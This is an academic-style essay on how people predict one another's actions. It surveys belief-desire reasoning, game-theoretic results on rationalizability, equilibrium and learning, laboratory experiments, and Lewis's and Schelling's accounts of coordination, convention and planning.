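Philosophers disagree about how often people need to think about one another's beliefs and desires. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that we do it constantly, and so successfully that we don't notice. In his example, a stranger phones him in New York and invites him to lecture in Arizona next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger can predict which airport Fodor will be at on Tuesday, although he has never seen Fodor do anything. Fodor thought the stranger could do this only by assuming that Fodor means what he says, wants to give the lecture and believes the flight will get him there. Dennett's case of the secretary of state who confesses to spying supports the same view, because nobody has a record of what happens after such a confession.

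José Luis Bermúdez argues that people can manage much of social life without working out what others believe or want. A customer in a restaurant has to recognise the waiter, and then both can follow the routine of ordering, eating and paying. She needn't consider what he believes or whether he wants to be there. Bermúdez thinks people need to consider beliefs and desires mainly when no routine applies or the usual one breaks down. People also teach one another these routines and object when someone departs from them, which makes the routines safer to rely on.

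Kristin Andrews defends a broader pluralism, on which reasoning about beliefs and desires is one method of prediction among several. People also use traits, stereotypes, past behaviour and what is normal in a situation. They expect a generous friend to offer to pay, a teenager to sleep late and a colleague who missed the last three meetings to miss the next. Andrews thinks attributing beliefs and desires matters more for explaining puzzling behaviour than for predicting ordinary behaviour. On her view, Fodor's caller may be relying only on the fact that people who accept an invitation usually turn up.

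A defender of Fodor can reply that some of these methods already involve purposes. To call a friend generous is partly to say what she wants for other people, and a customer who knows what waiters are for knows something about what her waiter is trying to do. If he drops her soup, she will expect him to bring another bowl, even if she has never seen a waiter drop one. This reply works less well for stereotypes and for other traits, such as clumsiness, because someone can expect a clumsy man to drop the soup without thinking that he wants to.

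An observer can also reason from someone's aim and circumstances without considering their beliefs. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* describes a theory in which this is called "teleology". Someone might predict in this way that the waiter will bring more soup. If people usually reason like this, Fodor is wrong about how often they think about beliefs, but Bermúdez and Andrews may still underestimate how often people think about purposes.

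The matter is hard to settle by asking whether people *could* be using beliefs and desires. Fodor held that this reasoning is so quick that we overlook it, so a person's failure to notice it is not evidence against his view. A pluralist can similarly describe almost any successful forecast as the use of some routine, even one as vague as "people whose train is cancelled find another way". Jha and colleagues add that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, as some philosophers have held, then working out someone's program may amount to working out their beliefs.

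### Evidence that would separate the views

A useful experiment would test a case in which observers would answer differently depending on which view is right. Suppose a customer comes in while a waiter wrongly believes that the kitchen has closed. An observer who relies on the waiter's routine will expect him to take her order, and so will one who reasons from his aim of serving customers and the fact that the kitchen is open. Only an observer who takes account of his belief will expect him to turn her away.

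This would show that people can predict from beliefs, which Bermúdez and Andrews don't deny. They disagree with Fodor about how often people do it when nobody has drawn their attention to the belief. Prompts can change predictions, as they did in the experiments about Bob, where participants predicted differently when the instructions told them that he might have formed a habit. Researchers could avoid such prompts by letting observers choose what to find out before they make a prediction. For example, they could charge observers for each fact about a stranger and record whether they ask what she did last week, what her job is, what she wants or what she knows.

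Researchers could also distract the observers or give them less time. Gershman and colleagues varied how rushed the man at the door was, but the observers could take as long as they liked to predict what he would do. If people normally assume that others will repeat their past behavior, and think about purposes only when they have time, then hurried observers should more often predict that a commuter will ignore a new shortcut. If people normally start from purposes, hurrying them should make little difference, or should make them overlook habit.

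Researchers could study how people predict one another outside the laboratory by interrupting them at random moments and asking what someone nearby will do next. They could then change one fact and ask again. For example, a passenger might expect the woman opposite to get off at the next stop, as she does every day. The researchers could ask whether he would still expect this if he learnt that she was going to visit her sister, or if he learnt instead that she had never taken this train before.

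## What happens when each agent is predicting the other?

The flood that closed the commuter's line did not depend on what anyone expected her to do. A fare dodger on the same line has a harder problem, because the ticket inspector may be predicting him too. He can sit in the front carriage or the rear one, and she has time to check only one of them. If he expects her to check the front, he should sit at the rear. But if she can work that out, she will check the rear, so he should sit at the front, and if she can work that out too, she will check the front. His best choice depends on which carriage she checks, which depends on where she predicts he will sit, which depends on what she thinks he expects her to do.

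Game theorists call a situation like this a game. They describe it by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. An observer who knows the payoffs can predict exactly what rational players will do in some games, but cannot rule out any action in others.

### Where the regress stops

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given forecast of what the others will do. One action dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. If one of a player's actions dominates all her others, she doesn't need to forecast what anyone else will do.

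Suppose Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |

Column gets 2 from Left whatever Row does, while Right gives her only 1 or 0, so Left dominates. Row has no dominant action, because Up is better against Left and Down against Right. But if he knows Column's payoffs and that she is rational, he can predict Left and play Up. The regress stops after one step because Column's choice doesn't depend on what she expects Row to do.

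Row doesn't have to be certain that Column will play Left. If he thinks she will with probability *p*, Up is worth 3*p* to him and Down is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*. Up is better whenever *p* is above one half, so he can have serious doubts about whether Column is paying attention and still be right to play Up.

Some games take many more steps of reasoning. Suppose each member of a large group names a number from 0 to 100, then pays a penny for every point between that number and two-thirds of the group's average. The average can't be above 100, so nobody has a reason to name more than 67. Anyone who realises that the others know this has no reason to name more than 44, and one more step lowers the limit to 30. After twelve steps the limit is below 1, and if the reasoning never stops, the only number left is 0.

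B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently turned this kind of reasoning into a definition in 1984. An analyst deletes every action that is not a best reply to any forecast of the other player's action. He then repeats this step, considering only forecasts about the actions still left, until he can delete nothing more. The actions that remain are called rationalizable. They are the ones an observer can't rule out if he knows only that the players know the game, are rational, know this about each other, and so on without end. In Row and Column's game, only Up and Left are rationalizable.

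People often stop well short of that. Someone who thinks the rest of the group will name numbers at random expects an average of 50 and names 33. Someone who expects everyone else to name 33 names 22. If the group consists mostly of such people, a player who names 0 will pay more than they do, although 0 is the only rationalizable number. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* reports an experiment in which about half the participants could take at least one step of this reasoning, whoever their opponents were. But some who took one step against computers appeared to take two or more against people. An observer forecasting such players needs to know what they all want and how far each of them thinks the others will reason.

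### A charge on Left

Suppose Row has played Up and Column has played Left for twenty rounds when someone imposes a charge of 3 on Left. Column now gets −1 from Left whatever Row does. Right still gives her 1 against Up and 0 against Down, so Right is now dominant. If Row knows about the charge and knows that Column does too, he switches to Down at once, though he has never seen her play Right, because Down gives him 2 against Right and Up gives him 0.

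Suppose Row ignores the other player's payoffs and counts her past actions instead. Under a rule called fictitious play, a player assumes the other will choose each action with a probability equal to its past frequency, then plays a best reply. After twenty Lefts and one Right, Row still gives Left a probability of 20/21, or 95 per cent. He plays Up as long as that probability is above one half, so he keeps playing it for twenty rounds after the charge and loses 2 in each, or 40 in all. In the next round the counts are equal and he is indifferent, and after one more Right he switches.

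Column gains from his slowness, because she gets 1 in each round that he plays Up and 0 after he switches. So she has no reason to tell him about the charge.

Row could react faster by giving more weight to recent rounds. If he gives each round 80 per cent of the weight of the one after it, he switches after four Rights and loses only 8. But he would then also switch away from Up after a short run of accidental Rights in a game that had not changed.

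The Row who reasons from payoffs can make the opposite mistake. If Column is exempt from the charge and he doesn't know it, he will switch to Down while she keeps playing Left. He then gets 1 instead of 3 until he notices that his forecasts keep failing, while the Row who counts would have kept getting 3.

### What players must know to be in equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Up and Left form one before the charge, and Down and Right form one after it. Economists often predict that players will be in equilibrium, but players can be rational and know one another's payoffs without being in one.

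Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what else the players would have to know. They began with a simple case in which every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do. The players are then in equilibrium by definition, and none of them needs to know what the others want. But this assumes that every player already has a correct forecast, without explaining how she got it.

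Their main results concern players who are unsure what the others will do. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she gives to the others' actions. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures. In a game between Rowena and Colin, any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose must be a best reply to what she expects of him, because he knows what she wants, what she expects and that she is rational. The same is true of any action that she thinks he might choose. Each conjecture therefore gives probability only to best replies to the other, as an equilibrium requires.

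With three or more players, two of them might disagree about what a third will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger needed two stronger conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The players must also have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. The paper gives examples to show that the result can fail if any condition is missing. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

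The hardest condition to meet is that the players know each other's conjectures. Rowena might find out Colin's payoffs from a price list, but to know his conjecture she has to know what he is predicting about her. In Row and Column's game she could work this out from the payoffs, but not in every game. If two friends want to meet and would be equally happy at either of two cafés, neither can work out from their aims which café the other expects.

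### Aims that predict unpredictability

The inspector and the fare dodger are playing a version of matching pennies, a game in which two people each turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. For each player, either carriage is a best reply to some forecast of what the other will do, so every action is rationalizable. Even someone who knows exactly what both players want, and knows that both are rational, can't rule out either carriage for either of them.

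No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, since one player would always rather have chosen the other carriage. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. If the dodger sits at the front with probability *p*, the inspector's expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 from checking the front and 1 − 2*p* from checking the rear. These payoffs are equal only when *p* is one half. If he sat at the front on 60 per cent of his trips, she could check the front every time and gain an average of 0.2 a trip, which would give him a reason to change. By the same argument, she has to check each carriage half the time.

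An observer can therefore predict from the players' aims that each will make their own choices unpredictable. He can expect the inspector to catch the dodger on about half the dodger's trips, and neither player to follow a pattern. But he still has one full bit of uncertainty about where each will go.

A change in one player's aims can also change what the other is predicted to do. Suppose the inspector comes to value a catch at the front at 2, a catch at the rear at 1 and a miss at 0. She is then indifferent between the carriages when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, so in equilibrium the dodger sits at the front on only a third of his trips. If he minds being caught equally in either carriage, she still checks each of them half the time. An observer who correctly saw that she preferred catches at the front would be wrong to expect her to check there more often.

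In Aumann and Brandenburger's account, each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about it, so neither player has to choose at random. The dodger may have his own reason for sitting at the front today, as long as the inspector can't guess it.

Suppose both of them use fictitious play. At the start, the inspector acts as if she had already seen him 1.5 times at the front and twice at the rear, and he acts as if he had seen her twice at the front and 1.5 times at the rear. He then sits at the rear once, at the front five times, at the rear nine times and so on, with each run four trips longer than the last. In the long run he divides his trips evenly between front and rear. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, cite a 1961 proof that in games like this the average behaviour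 of such players converges to the mixed equilibrium. But they point out that a regularity an outsider can see in the averages doesn't mean the players are learning to predict one another. An onlooker who noticed how the dodger's runs lengthen could predict nearly every trip, but the inspector never could, because she looks only at the totals.

### Adjusting without knowing the others' payoffs

Players who don't know what the others want might still reach an equilibrium by watching what they do and adjusting. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) examines whether any method of adjustment could guarantee this. A process is uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on her own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the others' payoffs. Most methods of learning from experience are uncoupled, since other people's actions are usually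 much easier to observe than their payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium, even if every game it might face has only one. Their theorem applies whether or not the players are rational. It assumes that players adjust their mixed strategies smoothly and continuously, respond only to the current strategies, and don't experiment at random. It also requires the process to be stable, so that the players return to equilibrium after a small departure from it.

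One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose A or B. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player gets nothing for matching the player she wants to differ from. She gets 1 for choosing B when that player chooses A, and an amount *a* for choosing A when that player chooses B. If that player chooses A with probability *x*, A is worth *a*(1 − *x*) to her and B is worth *x*. These are equal when

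*x* = *a*/(1 + *a*).

Player 3's payoffs therefore determine player 1's probability in equilibrium. If *a* is 1 for everyone, all three choose A with probability one half.

If player 3's *a* rises from 1 to about 1.08 and nothing else changes, player 1 chooses A with probability 0.52 in the new equilibrium and the others stay at one half. A process that reaches this equilibrium must keep player 1 at 0.52 there. But her rule ignores player 3's payoffs, so it must also keep her at 0.52 in the original game, where she should move back to one half. The same is true of 0.51, 0.49 and every other probability near one half, so her rule never corrects her own small departures, and the other players' rules don't correct theirs either.

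The players might still correct one another. However, a similar argument shows that near the equilibrium player 1 can respond only to departures by player 2, player 2 only to those by player 3, and player 3 only to those by player 1. If the strengths of these responses are *c*, *d* and *e*, small departures grow or shrink at rates *r* that satisfy

*r*³ = *cde*.

Unless *cde* is zero, this equation has three solutions, spaced evenly around a circle centred on zero in the complex plane. At least one has a positive real part, so some small departures grow. If *cde* is zero, all three solutions are zero and the process isn't stable in the required sense. So an uncoupled process that handles the neighbouring games correctly must fail in the original one.

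Uncoupled processes do still reach equilibrium in some special families of games. One is two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, so players who know their own payoffs can work out their opponent's. Another is games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated actions, which is why the Row who counts eventually gets to Down. In other games, some uncoupled processes stay close to equilibrium most of the time, but they keep leaving it.

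Players can also reach a different kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium, without knowing one another's aims. In such an equilibrium, players coordinate their actions, for example by following a traffic light, and none of them can gain by deviating while the others keep to their parts. *Dynamics and Equilibrium* (Hart 2008) describes simple rules that lead to correlated equilibria in the long run. One is regret matching, in which a player is more likely to switch to an action the more she would have gained by playing it in the past.

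Hart and Mas-Colell compared their result with Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest case, where each player knows her own payoffs and what the others will do. An uncoupled process uses exactly that information. The information is enough to keep rational players in an equilibrium they have already reached, but it does not guarantee that they will reach one.

### Rational players who cannot learn to predict

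Foster and Young asked whether perfectly rational players could do better if they used any method of learning they liked. In their example, A and B play matching pennies every day. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. If the prize is a dollar and both want money, both can work out that each will play heads half the time. But the loser could instead buy the winner a treat that depends on which sides the coins show. A gets an ice cream cone for two heads and a milk shake for two tails, while B gets a Coke or a bag of chips. Each knows their own tastes but not the other's, and can learn only from what the other plays.

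Suppose B seems to be alternating, so A forecasts tails and plays tails for certain. If B also forecasts well, she foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. No pair of definite choices lets both agents forecast correctly and play their best replies. For both to forecast well, at least one must randomise, and the other must know the odds.

A rational player randomises only if she is exactly indifferent between her options. Suppose B's forecast is that A will play heads with probability 0.127. Then B is indifferent only if

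0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake).

The left side is the value of heads to B and the right side is the value of tails. B based her forecast on the days played so far. Only a finite number of histories could have occurred by now, so she could have made only a finite number of forecasts, and each forecast gives one equation. But her utilities could have had any value within some range, so the chance that they exactly satisfy one of these equations is zero, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on one of a few chosen points. B therefore plays a definite action every day, and so does A, which means that at least one of them makes a bad forecast every day.

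James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who think only about the current round. It is harder to make for players who think ahead, because they might act to influence the other's later choices. Foster and Young's proof for these players supposes that both forecast well over a long stretch of rounds. In matching pennies, either player can get about zero on average by tossing a coin, and the two players' payoffs sum to about zero, so if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than zero. But if one were much more likely to play heads, the other would foresee it and make a clear profit. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch, which means both must stay indifferent throughout. This again requires their utilities to satisfy an exact equation, though a more complicated one, and the probability that they do is zero.

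The theorem applies to two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Each payoff is shifted by a small random amount, drawn once before play begins. Both players know the distribution of these amounts but see only their own payoffs. They value later rounds less than earlier ones, by any amount. If the random shifts are small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero. The players' behavior also does not come close to Nash equilibrium.

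The proof depends on the players being exactly rational. An exactly rational player who prefers heads even slightly must play it every time. With the same preference, a player who follows the logit rule would choose heads only slightly more often than tails, so the argument from indifference doesn't apply to her. Real people may therefore be easier to learn to predict than perfectly rational players.

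### Why other theorems say that players do learn

Two well-known results seem to contradict this. In 1991 Jordan studied rational players who consider one round at a time, know only their own payoffs, and start with a common prior over everyone's payoffs. He proved that their expectations about one another converge to Nash equilibrium.

Jordan judged predictions by a different standard from Foster and Young. Suppose the dodger doesn't know exactly how much the inspector values a catch in each carriage. After many trips, he may correctly conclude that half of the inspectors who would have acted as she has so far would check the front tomorrow. That forecast may match the equilibrium, in which case his expectations have converged to the right place by Jordan's standard. But this inspector's tastes make her certain to check one particular carriage. Foster and Young compare the forecast with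 what she will do, and by that standard it is badly wrong.

The other result comes from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". As Foster and Young explain it, each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might follow over the whole series of rounds. If each gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small, their forecasts will become accurate with probability one.

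This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem if the players in their games can't start with a grain of truth. John Nachbar had already argued that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose A and B each believe that the other is repeatedly tossing a biased coin, and each tries to learn how biased it is. On nearly every day, each player's best reply to his current estimate is to play heads for certain or tails for certain, so neither is actually tossing a coin. Each follows a strategy that the other never considered and can't discover by estimating the coin's bias. They could start with richer beliefs, but their best replies would then become more complicated too. Nachbar argued that in games like this it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the players' own best replies.

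### Payoffs and feedback in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether it helps more to know the other player's payoffs or their past actions by giving people one kind of information or both. In Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012), *Information and beliefs in a repeated normal-form game*, participants chose actions and stated their beliefs about what the other player would do. According to Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games*, participants played twenty rounds of a game that gave each player three actions and could be solved by deleting dominated actions. In the main version, participants knew both players' payoffs, learnt what had happened in the previous round and were matched with opponents at random. In other versions, they kept the same opponent, didn't know the opponent's payoffs, or received no feedback.

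Danz and colleagues classified actions and beliefs by how many steps of strategic reasoning they reflected. In every version with feedback, including the one without the opponent's payoffs, strategic play increased by 15 per cent over time and higher-level beliefs by 18 per cent. Without feedback, the increases were only 2 and 6 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant.

In an earlier version of *Information and beliefs in a repeated normal-form game*, Fehr, Kübler and Danz (2008) reported that knowing the other player's payoffs changed people's average choices and beliefs but had almost no effect on how these changed over repeated play. The 2010 version added that participants who lacked either payoff information or feedback did not get better at choosing the best reply to their own stated beliefs.

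The participants without feedback knew the payoffs, so in theory they could have solved the game before the first round if they had trusted one another to be rational. Perhaps they didn't carry the reasoning through, or doubted that their opponents would. Either way, they knew what the other player wanted but didn't arrive at the forecast that the theory of rationalizability derives from it. Participants who saw past actions but not the opponent's payoffs did learn, which fits the theory of adjustment, because this kind of game is one of the exceptions to Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem. The payoffs stayed the same for all twenty rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how well either group would have coped with a change like the charge on Left.

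Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter (2002) used a game closer to matching pennies. As Aoyagi and colleagues summarise it, pairs of people played sixty rounds of a game whose only equilibrium was mixed. The players' stated beliefs were not weighted averages of their opponent's past actions, and they chose the best reply to these beliefs at least three-quarters of the time. Yet simply counting the opponent's past actions, as in fictitious play, would have predicted the opponent better than the players' own beliefs did.

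Aoyagi and colleagues ran an experiment in which 302 people played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some participants played for exactly eight rounds. Defecting is dominant in the last round, so nobody who reasons this way will cooperate in the seventh to encourage cooperation in the eighth. The same argument then applies to the sixth round and so on back to the first, so rational players who trust one another's rationality will never cooperate. These participants expected plenty of cooperation in the first round and little in the last. Participants whose games ended at random still expected a high rate of cooperation in their last round. So people took account of how the ending changed the other player's incentives, but they didn't follow the argument back to the first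 round.

The participants' forecasts for the first round differed from the cooperation rates they had experienced by 16 to 21 percentage points on average, so they weren't just reporting what they had seen. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* adds that at least a third of them met a new sequence of actions in their final game, so those participants couldn't have relied only on counting past actions.

When players learn from each other's actions, a player can also act to change what the other expects. She might accept a lower payoff now so that her opponent learns to predict her correctly and responds in a way that later benefits both. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, in *Convergence*, found signs of such teaching in an experiment where about half the pairs settled on the equilibrium. In many of the other pairs, one player seems to have tried to teach the other to play the equilibrium before giving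 up.

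## How do agents coordinate when their purposes leave the action open?

Two drivers meet on a narrow road with no markings, in a country that neither of them knows. Both want to get past safely, and each knows that the other does. They will pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they will collide. If passing is worth 1 to each driver and a collision is worth 0, their payoffs are:

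| | He keeps left | He keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| She keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose she thinks he will keep left with probability *p*. Keeping left is then worth *p* to her and keeping right is worth 1 − *p*, so she should keep left if *p* is above one half. But she can't work out *p* from the payoffs. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout the table would leave the game unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping left is an equally good argument for keeping right. Reasoning about his expectations doesn't help either, because what he expects her to do depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on.

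Unlike the fare dodger and the ticket inspector, these drivers would both gain by being easy to predict. But an observer who knows only what they want can't even be confident that they will pass safely, since they would collide half the time if each picked a side by tossing a coin.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis called situations like this coordination problems. He defined a coordination equilibrium as a combination of actions in which nobody would have been better off if any one person, herself or someone else, had acted differently. In a coordination problem, the players' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two such combinations. In each one, every player has a definite reason to do her part if the others do theirs. In a game of pure coordination, the players' interests coincide completely, as the drivers' do.

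The drivers need only be more than 50 per cent confident of each other, but other problems require more confidence. In one of Lewis's examples, a player who does her part gains 3 if her partner does his and loses 26 if he doesn't. If she plays safe, she gets 0 if he does his part and 1 if he doesn't, so she should do her part only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that he will do his. Lewis also imagined a millionaire who will divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but will keep whatever he receives if even one does not. They all want the same outcome, yet Lewis would keep his $10. Even if each of the other 999 had a 99 per cent chance of sending the money, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would send it is about 1 in 23,000.

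### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) reported informal experiments on how people solve such problems without talking. In one, he asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win a prize if a partner named the same one. This game has the same structure as the drivers' game, with different labels. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails. Two people picked at random from that group would have matched about 75 per cent of the time.

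Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Each player chooses it because she expects the other to expect her to. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City, with no place arranged, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Nearly all chose to meet at noon. He noted that the choice of Grand Central may have reflected where he found his respondents, in New Haven, Connecticut.

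An option also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house as a meeting place and would all have met. The other four each chose a different crossroads.

Focal points can even lead people to pass up the outcome they prefer. In another version of the coin problem, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both said heads, and the prizes were reversed if both said tails. Most players in both roles said heads (16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs), although an observer who expected each player to name the side with the larger prize would have predicted tails from B. Given how the As chose, heads was the better choice for B, worth $1.45 on average against $0.82 for tails.

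Schelling also asked people to imagine that they and a partner had incomes of $100 and $150 and owed a joint tax of $25. Each wrote down the share they would pay, and if the shares added up to less than $25, each had to pay the full amount. Twelve of sixteen people divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead. The added details didn't change what anyone would pay for a given pair of answers, so an observer looking only at the payoffs would have had no reason to expect the shift.

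Schelling described his sample as unscientific, and conflict between the players may matter more than his results suggest. In some later experiments with two options, a difference of only two per cent in the payoffs made people coordinate less often than they would have by choosing at random.

A rational player also needs a reason to choose the option that stands out, since standing out doesn't make the outcome any better. Lewis suggested that people may tend to pick it as a last resort, or may only expect one another to have that tendency, or may expect one another to expect it. If these expectations are strong enough, each player has a good reason to choose the option, even if nobody would have picked it as a last resort.

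The philosopher Julius Schönherr argues that a player may reason from salience only if she suspends judgment about what other players expect others to do. Such beliefs could override salience. Suppose she and her partner are trying to give the same answer, heads or tails. If she were sure that he expected her to say tails, she would expect him to say tails and would say it herself, however much heads stood out.

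### Precedent and convention

People who have faced a coordination problem before can do what worked last time. Lewis treated precedent as one kind of salience, because a solution stands out when people know that they, or others like them, have already reached it.

Suppose the two drivers have both driven for years in the United States. She has hardly ever seen anyone keep left there, and she has no reason to think his experience has been different, so she infers that he expects her to keep right. She also knows that he wants to pass safely and is reasonably rational, so she can predict that he will keep right, and she does too. The drivers in the unfamiliar country knew just as much about each other's purposes, but they couldn't predict which side the other would choose because they didn't know how people had driven there in the past.

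Lewis called this reconstruction of another person's reasoning "replication". In principle, she may also have to reconstruct his attempt to reconstruct hers, and so on, but Lewis thought people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth order. People seldom need them. For example, the traffic she has seen already justifies her in expecting him to keep right, and each further layer only gives her another reason to keep right herself.

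She has never met this driver, so she relies on what she has seen other drivers do. Each of them only needs to have seen enough traffic to expect that the other has seen similar traffic, even if they have seen none of the same cars.

An observer can usually predict which side of the road people will drive on by counting cars, without thinking about anyone's purposes. But past counts can mislead him when drivers learn that everyone else is about to change sides. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, when the country switched to the right. An observer who relied only on past counts would have predicted that drivers would keep left on the first morning after the switch. One who knew that drivers wanted to match one another, and that they had all heard about the switch, would have predicted that they would drive on the right.

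A precedent can also be ambiguous. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Suppose you rang a friend yesterday, the line went dead, and you rang back. Today she rings you and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's call fits two descriptions. If the precedent was that you ring back, you should call, but if it was that the original caller rings back, you should wait. More calls would help, because only one description might fit all of them, and Oberlin's residents settled on having the original caller ring back. Lewis argued that any precedent fits countless descriptions, most of them so artificial that nobody notices them. People can follow precedents only because they tend to notice the same similarities.

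Once enough people follow a precedent, their actions lead others to expect the same, and those expectations give everyone a reason to continue. Lewis called the resulting regularity a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his fuller definition, under which a regularity *R* is a convention in a population if, whenever its members face the situation:

1. everyone conforms to *R*;
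2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone prefers universal conformity to *R*, provided at least all but one conform;
5. everyone would prefer universal conformity to some incompatible regularity *R′*, provided at least all but one conformed to that.

All of this must also be common knowledge. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow some exceptions.

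The fifth condition requires that people could have followed another regularity instead, which makes a convention arbitrary. Driving on the right meets this condition even where the police punish people for driving on the left. Lewis pointed out that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, whatever the police did.

Some critics think Lewis's definition demands too much of the people who follow a convention. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language, and he thought their language was still conventional. Margaret Gilbert objected to the requirement that people conform. She argued that there may be a convention in her circle of sending a note after a dinner party even if hardly anyone still sends one. Because "convention" can mean what people ought to do or what they usually do, someone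 predicting whether a note will arrive should check which is meant.

*Convention*, arguably still the standard account, was about groups. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions too, which coordinate her past and future selves. If a woman always hangs her keys on the same hook, she knows where to look for them in the morning. Another hook would have worked as well, so she couldn't have figured out which one she had used just from her purpose of finding the keys.

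### Plans

If the two drivers can talk beforehand, they can agree on a side. Lewis thought agreements work by producing the same mutual expectations as precedents do. Each driver can state what she intends to do without promising it, and can even reserve the right to change her mind, because once the other believes her, it is in her own interest to do what she said.

Announcing an intention is useful only if a person's present intentions are a good guide to her later actions. Bratman (1987) gave an account of why they should be, treating intentions as parts of larger, partial plans. Someone may want two incompatible things, such as lunch in two different places at one o'clock, but once she intends one of them, she has settled which to pursue. She has reason to settle some questions early, since deliberation takes time and other people may need to know what she will do.

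A plan usually begins as a sketch. A review of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the planner must fill it in with workable smaller plans when the time comes. Her plans must be compatible with one another and with her beliefs, and she needs a special reason to give up a plan she has adopted. In *Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives the example of someone who plans to go to Boston. She has to work out how to get there, she rules out options that would conflict with going, and she is under pressure not to reconsider unless she learns something new.

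Suppose two friends, a man and a woman, would be equally happy to meet at either of two cafés. On Monday she tells him she will be at the one by the river at one o'clock on Saturday. He can now expect her to turn down other invitations for that hour and to find some way of getting to the river. He still can't tell whether she will walk, cycle or take the bus, and she may not have decided, but he doesn't need to know that to meet her.

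How much he can rely on her depends on how often she reconsiders, even if her preferences stay the same. The cafés are equally good, so suppose she tosses a coin whenever she reconsiders. If she does this every day, he learns nothing from her announcement on Monday about where she will be on Saturday. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she does it on each of the five days from Tuesday to Saturday, the chance that she will be at the river is about 80 per cent. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day, it is about 98 per cent.

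Plans also complicate forecasts that score every option afresh. Suppose a woman has a plan for Saturday, and on Friday a cousin invites her to a lunch that day that she would have liked slightly better. If she treats Saturday as settled, she won't compare the two, so an observer should leave the lunch off the list of options. Scoring it would lead him to expect her to accept. If the cousin is in hospital, he should add a visit to the list, because she has probably learnt something that would make her reconsider. Bratman meant his requirements on plans as demands of rationality, so they describe how a consistent planner would act, not how often real people keep their plans.

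### Making oneself predictable

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki argue that, besides forecasting what others will do and responding, people shape themselves and one another so that these forecasts come true. In McGeer's view, talk about beliefs and desires helps to regulate people's behaviour as well as describe it. Suppose a man tells his colleagues that he has given up meat because he objects to how farmers treat animals. If he orders a steak at lunch, they will expect him to explain himself. He can act on his stated view or take it back, but he can't easily keep claiming to hold it while ignoring it. His colleagues can therefore predict that he will order something else more reliably than if he had kept his opinion to himself.

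Zawidzki calls the broader process mindshaping. It includes imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, all of which make members of a group more alike and so easier for one another to predict. He argues that people could not read one another's beliefs and desires as well as they do if mindshaping had not already made them more alike. Bermúdez's point that shared routines let a customer predict what a waiter will do fits this view.

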